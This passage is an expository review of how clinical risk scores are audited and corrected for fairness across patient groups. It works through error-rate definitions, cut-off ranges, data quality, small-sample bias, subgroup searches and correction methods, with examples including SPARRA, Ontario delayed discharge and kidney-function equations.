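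The auditors used the records of about 4.3 million people as they stood on 1 May 2016. They counted as a case anyone who had an emergency admission or died in the following year. The preprint by Thoma and colleagues gives an AUC of 0.77 overall, 0.76 for people over 65 and 0.71 for people under 25. The published paper reports that the score was well calibrated except in groups defined by ethnicity. Ethnicity was missing from the records of 11.5% of people, who were older on average.

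To get error rates, the auditors had to imagine a cut-off, so they tried all of them and drew a curve for each group. They called their measures false negative and false positive rates, but they divided by different totals from those used so far in this discussion. Their false negative rate is the false omission rate, the share of patients below the cut-off who turn out to be cases:

P(Y = 1 | R < t, G = g)

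They used "false positive rate" to mean the false discovery rate, which is the share of patients scoring at or above the cut-off who do not end up in hospital. They preferred the false omission rate because a general practitioner looking at a list of low scores wants to know how many of those patients will end up in hospital.

The choice of error rate can change which group seems worse off. In the worked example of two groups and a perfect score, a cut-off of 0.5 misses 12.5% of the cases in group A and 50% of those in group B, so group B seems worse off. But the false omission rate, the share of people below the cut-off who are cases, is 33% in group A and 22% in group B, which makes group A seem worse off. The two rates disagree because group A has more high-risk people, and its members below the cut-off tend to be closer to it.

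The Scottish results look much like this. People over 65 had a higher false omission rate and a lower false discovery rate than people under 25. An auditor who used sensitivity might well have concluded that the score works poorly for young people, since few of them score high enough to reach any cut-off.

Thoma and colleagues write that false negative rates differed substantially between all pairs of groups, but their curves show smaller differences than this suggests. The widest gap was about 12 percentage points between age groups, about 4 between the most and least deprived areas, about one between urban and rural areas, and under half a point between men and women. At the highest cut-offs, almost everyone falls below the cut-off, so each group's false omission rate is close to its base rate. Comparing those rates mainly shows what is already known, such as that pensioners go into hospital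 more often than teenagers.

The most useful part of the audit for a doctor may be the breakdown of missed cases. Among people who scored below 10 and still became cases, accidents and other external causes were over-represented, particularly among men, people under 25 and people in the most deprived areas. Respiratory illness was under-represented in most groups, so a low score is more reassuring about respiratory illness than about accidents.

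Thoma and colleagues advise against adjusting the score to close the gaps they found. If a practice can help only a fixed number of patients and wants to reach as many future admissions as possible, it should choose the patients with the highest scores regardless of group, because replacing any of them with a lower-scoring patient reduces the expected number of admissions reached. The argument depends on the score being well calibrated and on the practice having that aim. Thoma and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not study general practitioners' decisions, so they can't identify which groups, if any, lose out.

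One real rule existed for a while, the incentive to review patients who scored from 40 to 60. The curves do not describe it, because they assume that doctors act on everyone above a cut-off. Calibration is more informative, because if the score is calibrated in a group, between 40% and 60% of the patients reviewed in that group will be cases.

### What the existing measures assume

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, searched ten years of research for fairness measures proposed or applied in clinical prediction. They screened 820 records and found 62 measures in 41 studies. Thirty-three of the measures need a cut-off. Only 18 were designed for health care, and only one, the subgroup net benefit of Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, measures clinical usefulness.

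The reviewers recommend that researchers validating a model prioritize measures that need no cut-off, since cut-offs are often arbitrary. They recommend comparing AUCs between groups if the auditor also examines calibration. They advise caution with sensitivity and the false positive rate, and want both reported together. They advise against using the cross-group AUC for now because nobody has tested it enough in clinical settings.

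These counts show what researchers have invented, which may have little to do with what hospitals use. The objection to arbitrary cut-offs is good for SPARRA, where the auditors had to make one up, but weaker for statins. A doctor who follows the American guideline changes the advice at 5%, however the committee chose that figure, so patients on either side of it get different care. The reviewers themselves call for more measures of clinical usefulness, which generally need a cut-off, and suggest decision curves for each group.

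### Auditing a range of cut-offs

Even when nobody knows the exact cut-off, people usually know roughly where it will fall. A clinic won't restrict statins to patients with a risk of 60% or more, and a team of six nurses won't use a cut-off that requires them to phone half a city. An auditor can leave out the cut-offs that nobody would use and examine the rest.

One tool for this is the partial AUC, the area under the curve of sensitivity against the false positive rate between two chosen false positive rates, such as 0% and 10%. It works well for comparing two scores in the same patients, but it is flawed for comparing groups because the same false positive rate can correspond to a different cut-off in each group. In the worked example, keeping the false positive rate at or below 10% requires a cut-off of at least 0.80 in group A but only 0.54 in group B, so the auditor would be comparing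 the groups at cut-offs that no clinic uses together.

It is safer to set a range of scores and plot each group's error rates across it, as Thoma and colleagues did for the whole scale. A decision curve plots net benefit in the same way, with a larger penalty for each needless treatment at higher cut-offs.

Suppose an auditor knows only that doctors will prescribe a drug once a patient's risk reaches 3%, 5% or 10%, the three boundaries in the American guideline. Two groups of 1,000 patients have the same base rate, and the score gives every patient's true risk.

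| True risk | Patients in group E | Patients in group F |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | 400 |
| 4% | 0 | 300 |
| 8% | 500 | 100 |
| 20% | 100 | 200 |
| Total cases | 68 | 68 |

The comparison comes out differently at each boundary.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity, E | Sensitivity, F | Net benefit per 1,000, E | Net benefit per 1,000, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 88% | 88% | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| 5% | 88% | 71% | 31.6 | 34.7 |
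| 10% | 29% | 59% | 11.1 | 22.2 |

At a cut-off of 3%, the doctors find the same share of cases in both groups. At 5% they find a larger share in group E, but at 10% the share they find in group F is twice that in group E. The reversal occurs because the 500 people in group E with a risk of 8% all lose the drug when the cut-off rises from 5% to 10%. An auditor who averaged the difference in sensitivity evenly over every cut-off from 3% to 10% would get less than two percentage points and might report no problem.

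Comparing net benefit gives a more consistent result, since group F's is never lower than the other group's. At the 5% cut-off, group F has lower sensitivity but far fewer needless treatments (252 against 540). Comparing the groups' net benefit is fair here only because their base rates are equal.

Real patients' scores can bunch together in the same way. Bellibatlu and colleagues moved the cut-off of several models and counted the patients whose classification changed. These were up to 49.1% of patients in the American hospital records of people with diabetes, and up to 64.2% of people in a 2024 health survey that had dropped its questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol. For so many classifications to change, many scores must lie within the range over which the cut-off moved.

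If one group does worse at every plausible cut-off, the auditor can report that without knowing which cut-off the clinic will choose. If the group that does worse changes within the plausible range, whoever sets the cut-off is also choosing which group does worse, and should first see the curves showing each group's results across that range.

### Which audit fits which use

For statins, the auditor should start from the published cut-offs, check calibration near each one in every group, and compare net benefit there. The audit has to apply the whole rule, including the 30-year route, and someone has to repeat it when the guideline or the score changes.

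A care-management team's cut-off depends on staffing, so it is best to audit a range of cut-offs. The Medicaid teams in Washington State worked from the top 30% of their list. An auditor could plot each group's sensitivity and net benefit from the top 20% to the top 40%, which would allow for heavy sick leave or one or two new hires.

The liver waiting list has no cut-off, so calibration in each group matters most. A score that understates one group's risk of death moves all its members down the list, as earlier versions of MELD did to women. Cross-group ranking is a useful second check, provided the auditor then asks whether a gap reflects an error or a real difference in urgency.

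An audit of SPARRA should measure the score's calibration and AUC in each group. Error curves can still show doctors the error rates they would get if they adopted a cut-off. But to learn whether the score is used fairly, Public Health Scotland would need records of which patients general practitioners contacted after seeing their scores.

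## Whether the data can support an audit

An auditor compares a score with recorded outcomes in a sample of patients, so the result can be no more reliable than the records and the sample. Either can be badly wrong even when every figure in the audit looks normal. The auditor also needs enough patients in each group, and often has too few from small groups.

### When doctors miss cases

Suppose a district has 1,000 residents, of whom 200 have an 80% risk of a disease and 800 have a 10% risk. Doctors diagnose only half of the cases at each level of risk. Their records will therefore show a diagnosis for 40% of the high-risk residents and 5% of the others. A model trained on those records will give the two groups scores of 40% and 5%, half their true risk.

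An auditor who checks calibration will find that 80 of the 200 people who score 0.4 have a diagnosis, as predicted. An auditor who checks error rates at a cut-off of 0.3 will find that the score flags 80 of the 120 recorded cases, a sensitivity of 67%. It also flags 120 people with no diagnosis, who look like false positives, although 80 of them are ill.

Comparing districts may not help. As in the earlier diabetes example, a healthier district with complete records could have the same scores and recorded outcomes, and therefore the same error rates. An equally ill district with complete records would differ because its high-risk residents would score 0.8. At a cut-off of 0.5, its sensitivity would be 67%, compared with zero in the first district. But an auditor could easily attribute that difference to the first district's recorded base rate, which is only half as high. Missed cases therefore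 undermine both score-level and threshold-level audits.

According to *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026), doctors usually test people more often if they already consider them high-risk, so the cases they miss aren't random. This can make a score look better than it is. If doctors in the example diagnosed 144 of the 160 cases among high-risk residents but only 24 of the 80 among the others, the AUC calculated from the records would be 0.89, while the true AUC is 0.81.

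The paper's remedy is to estimate each patient's chance of being diagnosed if doctors diagnosed them at the same rate as a reference group. In simulations, the underdiagnosed group had 34% more cases than an uncorrected model predicted, and 2% more than the corrected model did. The method can't recover cases that doctors also miss in the reference group.

### Comparing scores with a separate measure of need

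Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in a cost-based score by comparing it with patients' health. RISED, a set of checks that Bellibatlu and colleagues designed for use before a hospital adopts a score, includes a similar comparison. The auditor chooses a measure of need and calculates its rank correlation with the score, with a target of at least 0.70. The correlation is 1 if both put patients in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The auditor also subtracts each group's average need from its average score, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, and looks for differences of more than 0.10.

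The measure of need has to meet three conditions. It must not depend on the outcome the model was trained to predict or on the data behind that outcome. A clinician must be able to defend it as a sign of need rather than of how much care people received. And it must come from outside the data that feed the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues suggest nurses' ratings of severity, triage levels, or deaths after discharge taken from another source. The comparison also depends on the measure being equally accurate in every group. If triage nurses underrate pain in one group, their ratings could hide the problem the auditor is looking for.

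The published tests on real patients don't meet these conditions. They mostly used measures that were also inputs to the model, such as earlier hospital stays, so a high correlation partly reflected the model's use of those inputs. The researchers have tried triage levels only on a demonstration dataset that was too small to support a conclusion.

The correlation also depended heavily on the choice of measure. In one American health survey it was 0.54 when need meant a diagnosis of diabetes and 0.83 when it meant average blood sugar (HbA1c). Bellibatlu and colleagues treat such disagreement as a reason to look for a better measure, and they don't let this check block a score by itself. But some of the disagreement is a matter of arithmetic. When need is a yes-or-no label, the highest possible rank correlation is

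√(3 × base rate × (1 − base rate))

In this survey 13.1% of people had diabetes, so even a perfect score could have reached only 0.58, below the target of 0.70. The result of 0.54 was close to that maximum.

Comparing a group's average risk score with its average illness count can also mislead, because a count rescaled to run from 0 to 1 is not a probability. In a simulated population, the difference between the two averages exceeded the limit in every racial group, which may only mean that the scales didn't match. It is safer to compare average need across groups among patients with the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

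### Unequal performance without unfairness

Equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness even when the outcomes are accurate and the sample represents the population, as Pfohl and colleagues argued in 2025. They use causal diagrams to work out which differences between groups an auditor should expect.

Under covariate shift, the same inputs carry the same risk in every group. Its diagram has three points: the inputs, the outcome and the group. An arrow runs from the inputs to the outcome because smoking, for instance, causes heart attacks. A two-headed arrow joins the group to the inputs because some unmeasured circumstance, such as living conditions, is linked to both. No arrow joins the group directly to the outcome.

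If the diagram is right, the best possible model will be calibrated in every group, even without group membership as an input. But its average performance can still vary between groups, as in the retirement village. Suppose every patient in two districts has a risk of either 10% or 40%, and the score always gives the correct risk. The mean squared error is 0.09 for patients at 10% risk and 0.24 for those at 40%, whose outcomes are harder to predict. If 80% of patients in the first district and 20% in the second are at low risk, the error will be 0.12 in the first and 0.21 in the second, so the score will look far less accurate in the second even though every patient's risk is correct.

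To check for this, Pfohl and colleagues weight the patients in the whole population so that their mix of inputs matches the group's, then compare the weighted result with the group's own. In the example, weighting the population to match the second district gives an error of 0.21, the same as the district's own, so the mix of patients explains the gap. If unmeasured pollution raised the risk in the second district, the diagram would need another link, between group and outcome. Patients with the same inputs would then have different risks in the two districts, and weighting would generally leave some of the gap unexplained.

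The auditor can also match patients on their outcomes or scores. Matching on outcomes suits a disease that produces the same symptoms in every group but is more common in some groups than in others. Matching on scores tests whether people with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group.

Pfohl and colleagues tested these checks on simulated data and Californian census records, but not on patient data. In the census data, differences in inputs explained much of the variation in model performance between racial and ethnic groups when the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000. Input differences generally did not explain the variation when the task was to predict who had public health insurance.

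Weighting can also make a bad model look acceptable. If a model uses the inputs poorly but in the same way for everyone, matching on inputs will make its errors look like a result of the mix of patients. Matching on scores would miss the earlier case in which a calibrated score left out hospital stays in one district. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend these checks in addition to ordinary comparisons between groups.

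### Patients missing from the sample

The checks can fail altogether if patients' chance of entering the data depends on both their outcome and their group. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data included 80% of people without the outcome, but only half of those with it in one group and a quarter in the other. In such a sample, patients with a true risk of 50% would appear to have a risk of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model that used each patient's group could be calibrated in the sample but would understate risk in the population, especially in the second group. The auditor could detect this only by learning how people entered the data.

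Excluding people with incomplete answers can also distort a sample. Bellibatlu and colleagues began with 457,670 people in a telephone survey and kept the 44,888 who had answered every question they needed. Of those, 21.1% reported coronary heart disease or a past heart attack, compared with 7.5% in another national survey they used. This group was probably not typical of American adults, so an audit based on it may not apply to anyone else.

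The people missing from a faulty sample determine which results it distorts. The table compares three simple faults within one group. "Right" means that the figure matches the whole population.

| Fault | Calibration | AUC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors miss half of the cases at random | Wrong | Too low | Right | Too high |
| Half of the cases, at random, never enter the sample | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
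| Most low-scoring patients never enter the sample | Right | Wrong | Too high | Too high |

Suppose the original district's records were complete, but an auditor examined all 200 high-risk residents and only 200 of the other 800. Sensitivity would appear to be 89% instead of 67%, while calibration at each score would be unaffected. Samples like this are especially risky for threshold-level audits because hospitals often follow up high-risk patients most closely. Missing cases do more harm to calibration checks. Net benefit is wrong in all three situations because it depends on how common cases are in the sample.

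### Why small groups look badly calibrated

To measure calibration error, auditors usually put patients into bins by score. They take the absolute difference between the average score and the observed rate in each bin, then average these differences across bins. Chance pushes some observed rates up and others down, but these errors don't cancel out because the differences are absolute.

Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated and everyone in a bin has a 20% risk. With 2,500 patients in the bin, the observed event rate will differ from 20% by an average of about 0.6 percentage points due to chance. With 25 patients, the average gap is about 6 points. An auditor who compared the gaps for a large group and a small one could wrongly conclude that the score was ten times worse for the small group.

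Petersen and colleagues therefore use a corrected measure, which squares each gap and subtracts the amount that chance would be expected to add. For a bin with n patients and an observed rate of y, the result is

(average score − y)² − y(1 − y)/(n − 1)

If 7 of 25 patients with a score of 0.2 have the outcome, the observed rate is 28%. The squared gap between the score and the observed rate is 0.0064. Subtracting the correction of 0.0084 leaves a contribution of −0.002 from this bin. Because contributions can be negative, bins can offset one another. The auditor averages the contributions, weighted by bin size, and takes the square root.

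The choice of bins also matters. Petersen and colleagues put equal numbers of patients in each bin, at least ten, and use as many bins as possible while the observed rate still rises from one bin to the next. They compared several measures on simulated scores, some perfectly and some poorly calibrated. The standard measures were badly biased when the sample was small and the score was well calibrated, and the combined method did best. Under this measure, the less well calibrated groups in their depression registry still tended to be the small ones, so the bias of the standard measures can't explain that pattern.

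The gap between the best and worst groups' AUCs has this bias, but the AUC for a single group does not. In RISED, the auditor subtracts the lowest AUC from the highest, so adding a group can widen the gap but never narrow it. In one national survey, the gap fell from 0.328 to 0.221 when the researchers dropped two racial groups with about 14 and 26 people in the test data. That is still well above the framework's limit of 0.05.

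### How many patients an audit needs

Petersen and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval for every group, calculated by repeatedly drawing random samples from the group's patients and recalculating the measure. They tried this on a Catalan dataset of 4,652 young offenders, using a fifth of them for testing. Although they excluded groups with fewer than 100 people in the test data, the intervals were still too wide for reliable statements about fairness.

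They prefer a separate interval for each group over an interval for the difference, so that experts see all the information. But readers often assume that overlapping intervals mean there is no real difference. If two separate groups have AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76, each give or take 0.04, the intervals overlap, yet the difference is statistically significant. Reporting both kinds of interval would be sensible.

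Bellibatlu and colleagues pass a score if the whole interval for its AUC gap is below 0.05 and fail it if the whole interval is above 0.05. Otherwise, they call the result inconclusive. With 2,000 patients in the test data, a simulated score with a gap of 0.059 was inconclusive because its interval ran from 0.042 to 0.066.

Small samples are often a greater problem for threshold-level audits than for calibration checks, because only cases count towards sensitivity. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit on simulated patients across 16 diseases. By their formula, an auditor needs about 1,300 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point gap in sensitivity when sensitivity is around 30%. If one patient in ten is a case, that means about 13,000 patients per group. A calibration check can use every patient, although a check near one cut-off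 can use only those who score close to it.

The groups in the simulation were far smaller, with a median of 308 patients. The gap in error rates between age groups averaged 11 percentage points and was not statistically significant for any disease, but the audit could reliably detect such gaps only if they were at least 33 points. So Roy and colleagues rightly refuse to call the lack of significance evidence that the model treated age groups equally, and they recommend publishing the smallest detectable gap next to every result.

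Confirming that a score meets a fairness standard takes the most data when the score only just meets it. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied how organisations choose fair rules for services such as call centres and emergency departments. They found that, near a critical limit, the amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the distance to that limit. If the same relationship holds for scores and the limit is a gap of five points, confirming that a true gap of 4.5 points is acceptable takes 16 times as much data as confirming a gap of 3. The amount of data needed also depends on the measure, because every patient contributes to an average but few contribute to an estimate of extreme outcomes.

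### Finding groups that nobody listed

Patients belong to several groups at once, and two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and five levels of deprivation give 200 combinations. In a sample of 10,000 patients, the average combination has 50 people and, with a base rate of 10%, five cases. If an auditor tested all 200 at the usual 5% significance level, about ten would appear to have a problem by chance. Broader groups such as women and people over 70 contain more patients, but a fault that affects only women over 70 would be diluted in both.

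In August 2026, Neher and Wolfson published a search method they call an unfairness tree. The program orders patients by each characteristic in turn and tracks the running shares of all observed deaths and all predicted deaths. If people under 60 account for 20% of observed deaths but 30% of predicted deaths, the score overstates their risk relative to that of older people.

The program takes the largest difference between the two totals and compares it with the results of shuffling the data 500 times. It divides the patients by the characteristic with the strongest evidence of an error, then repeats the process within each group. It stops when no characteristic passes the test or when the tree is five levels deep. Because the totals are shares, a score that doubled everyone's risk would produce no split, so an auditor needs to check overall calibration first.

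In simulations with 1,000 patients and no error in the score, the tree found a false difference about 5% of the time. It identified the characteristics behind a large error in 92% of tests, but those behind a small error in only 6%. Neher and Wolfson also applied it to 30,510 patients from a trial of heart attack treatments. One of the models underpredicted deaths in a group of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no history of cardiovascular disease. Few auditors would have listed that group in advance. Many of the patterns reappeared in patients held out for testing.

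The method's correction for the effects of treatment is fairly safe in this trial because the trial assigned treatments at random. In ordinary care, doctors choose treatments for reasons that may not be in the records, so the correction could be wrong. The tree can also search for differences in sensitivity at a cut-off, but that search uses fewer patients, so faults in calibration are easier to find.

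Modenesi and colleagues are more careful about what a search can prove. They form groups of similar patients in one sample and test them in another, so a chance pattern in the first is unlikely to be mistaken for a finding. They label a group "untested" if it has too few patients or too few expected cases, and for the other groups they state how large an error the data rule out. When they planted no error, the false alarm rate was usually near or below 5%, but it rose to 9.1% in a search for local errors when patients from the same unit, such as a hospital, tended to have similar outcomes.

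In their test on the care-management data, the cost score had its largest error among the sickest 3% of patients, predicting 4.3 chronic conditions when they had 7.7. But in the district where doctors missed half of the cases at random, the scores match the records in every part of the population, so neither method would flag any group.

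## What happened when scores were corrected

When an audit finds a fault in a score, a developer can rescale the finished numbers, penalise differences between groups during training, or change the inputs. Replacing a misleading outcome, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with cost, is a more fundamental change because it alters what the score predicts. Researchers have tried most of these corrections only on stored records. Hospitals have adopted a few, and in one case it is possible to count the patients who moved up a waiting list.

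### Delayed discharge in Ontario

The Ontario model of delayed discharge shows how hard it can be to tell whether a correction worked. Ghazalbash and colleagues wanted fairness measures that need no cut-off, because hospitals would use the score to decide whom to help first and how much help to give. They compared women with men, rural patients with urban patients, and people from the fifth of areas with the most residential instability (where many residents live alone or rent) with everyone else.

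Of 8.9 million admissions, 8.9% led to a delay. The rate was 10.3% for women and 7.6% for men, so an accurate score should rank women somewhat higher than men on average. The rate was also higher in the least stable areas (11.0%) than elsewhere (8.1%), and higher for urban patients (9.1%) than for rural ones (7.7%).

The researchers divided one group's result by the other's, so a ratio of 1 means equal results. The model ranked patients about equally well within each group, and the ratios for cross-group ranking were generally above 0.9. Calibration differed more, particularly by sex and residential instability, where the ratios often fell outside the researchers' acceptable range of 0.8 to 1.2.

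The researchers had trained the models on a balanced sample, so the raw scores were far too high. They corrected them with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression with the model's score as its only input. The table shows the results on the patients held back for testing. The intercept shows whether risks are too high or too low overall, and the slope shows whether they are too spread out or too bunched.

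| | AUC | Reported calibration error | Intercept (ideal 0) | Slope (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, raw | 0.799 | 0.362 | −2.32 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression, rescaled | 0.799 | 0.144 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Boosted trees, raw | 0.822 | 0.323 | −2.26 | 0.80 |
| Boosted trees, rescaled | 0.822 | 0.138 | 0.31 | 1.14 |

Rescaling everyone's score with the same formula leaves patients in the same order, so neither the AUC nor the cross-group AUC could change. Calibration improved overall, but the ratios between groups moved further from 1. The researchers then fitted a separate formula for each group. Dividing patients by residential instability worked best and brought the ratio for sex to 0.975, but the ratios for rural residence and residential instability stayed between 1.21 and 1.36. Dividing patients by sex nearly equalised calibration between women and men but did less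 for residential instability.

Separate formulas keep the order within each group but can change the order between groups. The cross-group ratios varied between about 0.9 and 1.1, which the researchers considered acceptable. But when a ratio crosses 1, the advantage in the queue passes from one group to the other.

The reported calibration errors are hard to believe. A model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have an average error of 0.089, because 8.9% of admissions led to a delay. The rescaled models reportedly had larger errors than that, even though the logistic regression had an almost ideal intercept and slope. This is possibly because the calculation gave every range of scores equal weight, so the few patients with very high scores counted as much as the great majority with low ones.

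The ratio between two groups' errors is also a poor guide to how much a correction matters. Suppose a score is wrong by 33 percentage points for women and 30 for men, and rescaling reduces the errors to 2 points and 1 point. The ratio rises from 1.1 to 2, even though both errors are much smaller and the gap between them has shrunk from 3 points to 1. Something like this may have happened in Ontario, since the reported overall error fell by more than half.

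The test on later patients raises another doubt. The rescaled boosted trees had an intercept of 0.0000000006 and a slope of 1.00. Such exact results would be expected if the rescaling formula were fitted to the same patients used to test it, and they would not be good evidence of how well it works on new patients. In the same test, logistic regression had an intercept of 1.02, so the real odds of delay were nearly three times the predicted odds. Ghazalbash and colleagues attribute this to a change in the underlying risk over time, but such a change should have affected both models.

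The estimates of clinical usefulness have a similar problem. Judging by the intercept and slope, patients with a raw score of 20% had an actual risk of about 3%. Acting on raw scores above 20% would have meant helping many low-risk patients. Rescaling should therefore have changed the net benefit considerably, but the study reports only marginal changes. Its evidence on ranking is more convincing than its evidence on calibration. No hospital had used the corrected score to arrange care.

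### Penalties for unequal scores

A developer can also ask for equality while the model is learning. Training normally minimises the average prediction error. With a fairness penalty, it minimises

prediction error + λ × difference between groups

where a larger λ makes the model give up more accuracy to reduce the difference.

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested fairness penalties in 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic. The databases covered about 199,000 patients at Stanford, 8.1 million insured Americans and 26,000 intensive care patients in Boston. The outcomes included death in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days. Some penalties pushed the groups towards the same distribution of scores. Others did so only among patients with the same outcome, which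 is the separation criterion. The researchers set λ, the weight of the penalty, at ten values from 0.001 to 10.

Models trained without a fairness penalty were well calibrated in each group but ranked patients more accurately in some groups than in others. For readmission at Stanford, the AUC was 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for White patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. As the penalties based on separation grew stronger, ranking accuracy fell in nearly every group and calibration generally got worse. A model can reduce such a penalty by becoming less accurate for the groups where it had been most accurate.

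Cross-group ranking usually declined along with the AUC. Sometimes the groups' figures moved closer together, as one group's improved and others' worsened. A strong penalty meant to equalise the scores of readmitted women and men instead increased the difference between them, from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

In the most encouraging exception, a penalty for different overall distributions raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69 in the readmission model. But the Stanford data included only about 450 readmissions among Black patients, and the test set held a tenth of the patients, so it would have included roughly 45 of those readmissions. With so few, the 0.03 gain could easily be due to chance.

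Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that imposing equality during training as a fixed limit, instead of a penalty, might reduce accuracy less. But in their later statin experiments, strong penalties also reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group.

### Corrections that cost little accuracy

Other methods correct only the errors they find. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* applied two of them to models that predicted which patients the hospital would admit, using data from 160,016 visits by adults to a Boston emergency department and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital. One method was multicalibration, and the other trained the model to reduce the share of admissions missed in whichever group had the highest share, while keeping overall accuracy high.

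The researchers compared correcting for race and gender separately with correcting for combinations of the two, such as Asian men or Black women. For adults, the average calibration error across these combined groups fell from 0.083 to 0.074 with separate correction and to 0.065 with correction for combinations. For children, it fell from 0.111 to 0.086 and 0.080, respectively. Correcting for combinations also reduced the average share of missed admissions from 14.2% to 12.5% for adults and from 10.8% to 10.2% for children. The AUC stayed within 0.01 of its original value throughout.

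These gains are modest but more believable than the Ontario figures, because the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 random splits of the data. But the tests all used the same visits, so the very small p-values are little evidence of what would happen at other hospitals.

The outcome, hospital admission, is a greater concern because it is a doctor's decision. Staff admitted White adults in 38.8% of visits and Black adults in 13.7%. Age and severity may explain much of that difference. But if doctors also sent home some Black patients who needed admission, calibrating the score in each group would reproduce those mistakes more closely.

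Better calibration also does not guarantee more equal error rates. Roy and colleagues compared two corrections in 48 KAISEN simulation runs, three for each disease. They rescaled the scores separately for each insurance group, then chose a cut-off for each group to reduce the gap in error rates.

| | Original score | Rescaled by group | Rescaled, with group cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average calibration error | 0.064 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
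| Average gap in error rates | 51 points | 52 points | 22 points |
| Runs in which the gap narrowed | – | 19 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

Rescaling improved calibration in 33 runs but widened the gap in error rates in 28, much as one would expect from the earlier examples of inframarginality.

The reported results hide the drawbacks of the separate cut-offs, despite their apparent success. Roy and colleagues found no loss of AUC, but changing the cut-offs could not have affected it because AUC does not depend on them. They did require overall accuracy to stay at 96% or more of its original level, but accuracy treats a missed case and a needless treatment as equally bad, and few clinics would see them that way. The size of the improvement also depends on the faults and group sizes built into the simulation, so we can't use it to predict what a real hospital would gain.

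### Making two groups' scores match

Some developers go further and adjust the scores until both groups have the same distribution. They usually use optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while moving the scores as little as possible. It ranks patients within each group and pairs each patient with the one at the same rank in the other group.

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, worked out which adjusted score stays closest to the original, measured by squared error, while giving both groups the same distribution. For a patient in group a with score f, it is

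new score = pₐ × f + (1 − pₐ) × m

where pₐ is group a's share of all patients and m is the score at the same rank in the other group.

Suppose groups A and B have three patients each, and every original score is the patient's true risk.

| Rank within the group | Risk in group A | Risk in group B | New score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Lowest | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

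A nurse with time for two calls who follows the original score will call the group A patients at 0.9 and 0.6 and reach 1.5 cases on average. A nurse who follows the new score will call one patient from each group and reach 1.4 cases on average, a small loss.

The damage to calibration is larger. A score of 0.7 now means a 90% risk in group A and a 50% risk in group B, although it is still right on average across the two groups.

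Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, measured this kind of damage when developers remove group differences inside a model, before it produces a score. On a standard dataset for predicting high income, they calculated each group's error as the gap between its average outcome and its average prediction. The two groups' errors differed by 2 percentage points for an ordinary model. The difference rose to 23 points when the model's internal data had to look the same for both groups, and the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.79. When the data had to match only among people with the same outcome, the difference was 15 points and the AUC was 0.86.

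The milder version, which matches scores only among patients with the same outcome, has a clinical drawback of its own. If patients with a disease are sicker in one group than in the other, matching their scores removes information about severity. But Parikh and colleagues prove that these scores stay matched if the disease becomes more common in one group but still produces the same signs. This is generally not true of scores matched across all patients.

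Developers can also move the scores only part of the way. In *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022) search for the distance that minimises the average gap in error rates over all cut-offs. On income data, moving scores about three-quarters of the way reduced the average gap in sensitivity between racial groups from 22 percentage points to 2.5, while the AUC fell from 0.834 to 0.816. In the example above, moving halfway would give group B's highest-risk patient, whose real risk is 0.5, a score of 0.6, and group A's middle patient, whose real risk is 0.6, a score of 0.5.

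*FairPOT* changes only the highest scores in the disadvantaged group and leaves the other group's scores unchanged. Group B's highest-risk patient, for example, could go from 0.5 to 0.9. Its developers at Duke University adjust the share of scores they change to balance cross-group ranking against overall AUC. They can also restrict the comparison to the top of the list, where patients compete for help.

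Whether that distorts the scores or repairs them depends on why they differed. In the district where doctors missed half the cases, residents with risks of 80% and 10% had scores of 0.4 and 0.05. Raising those scores to match an equally ill district with complete records would make them correct. Averaging the two districts' scores would give 0.6 and 0.075, which are wrong for both. A developer therefore has to know the groups' real risks before choosing how to match their scores, and with that knowledge could usually correct the score directly.

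### Kidney function and the transplant queue

The best-known correction in practice was to an estimate of kidney function, which doctors use much as they use a risk score. Laboratories use age, sex and the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. Until recently, many American laboratories also multiplied the result for Black patients by a fixed number, which was 1.159 in a widely used equation from 2009. In the studies behind that equation, Black participants had, on average, better kidney function than others with the same creatinine level, age and sex.

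The 2009 equation's multiplier for Black patients affected who met clinical cut-offs. Adults in the United States can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function is 20 or lower, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size, or once they start dialysis. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 17.5 without the multiplier had an estimate of 20.3 with it, and had to wait for the disease to get worse before qualifying.

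In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021), Inker, Eneanya and colleagues fitted a new equation that leaves race out and compared estimates with direct measurements of kidney function. A positive number in the table means the equation overestimated kidney function.

| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, other participants |
|---|---|---|
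| 2009, with the multiplier | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, without the multiplier | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, fitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

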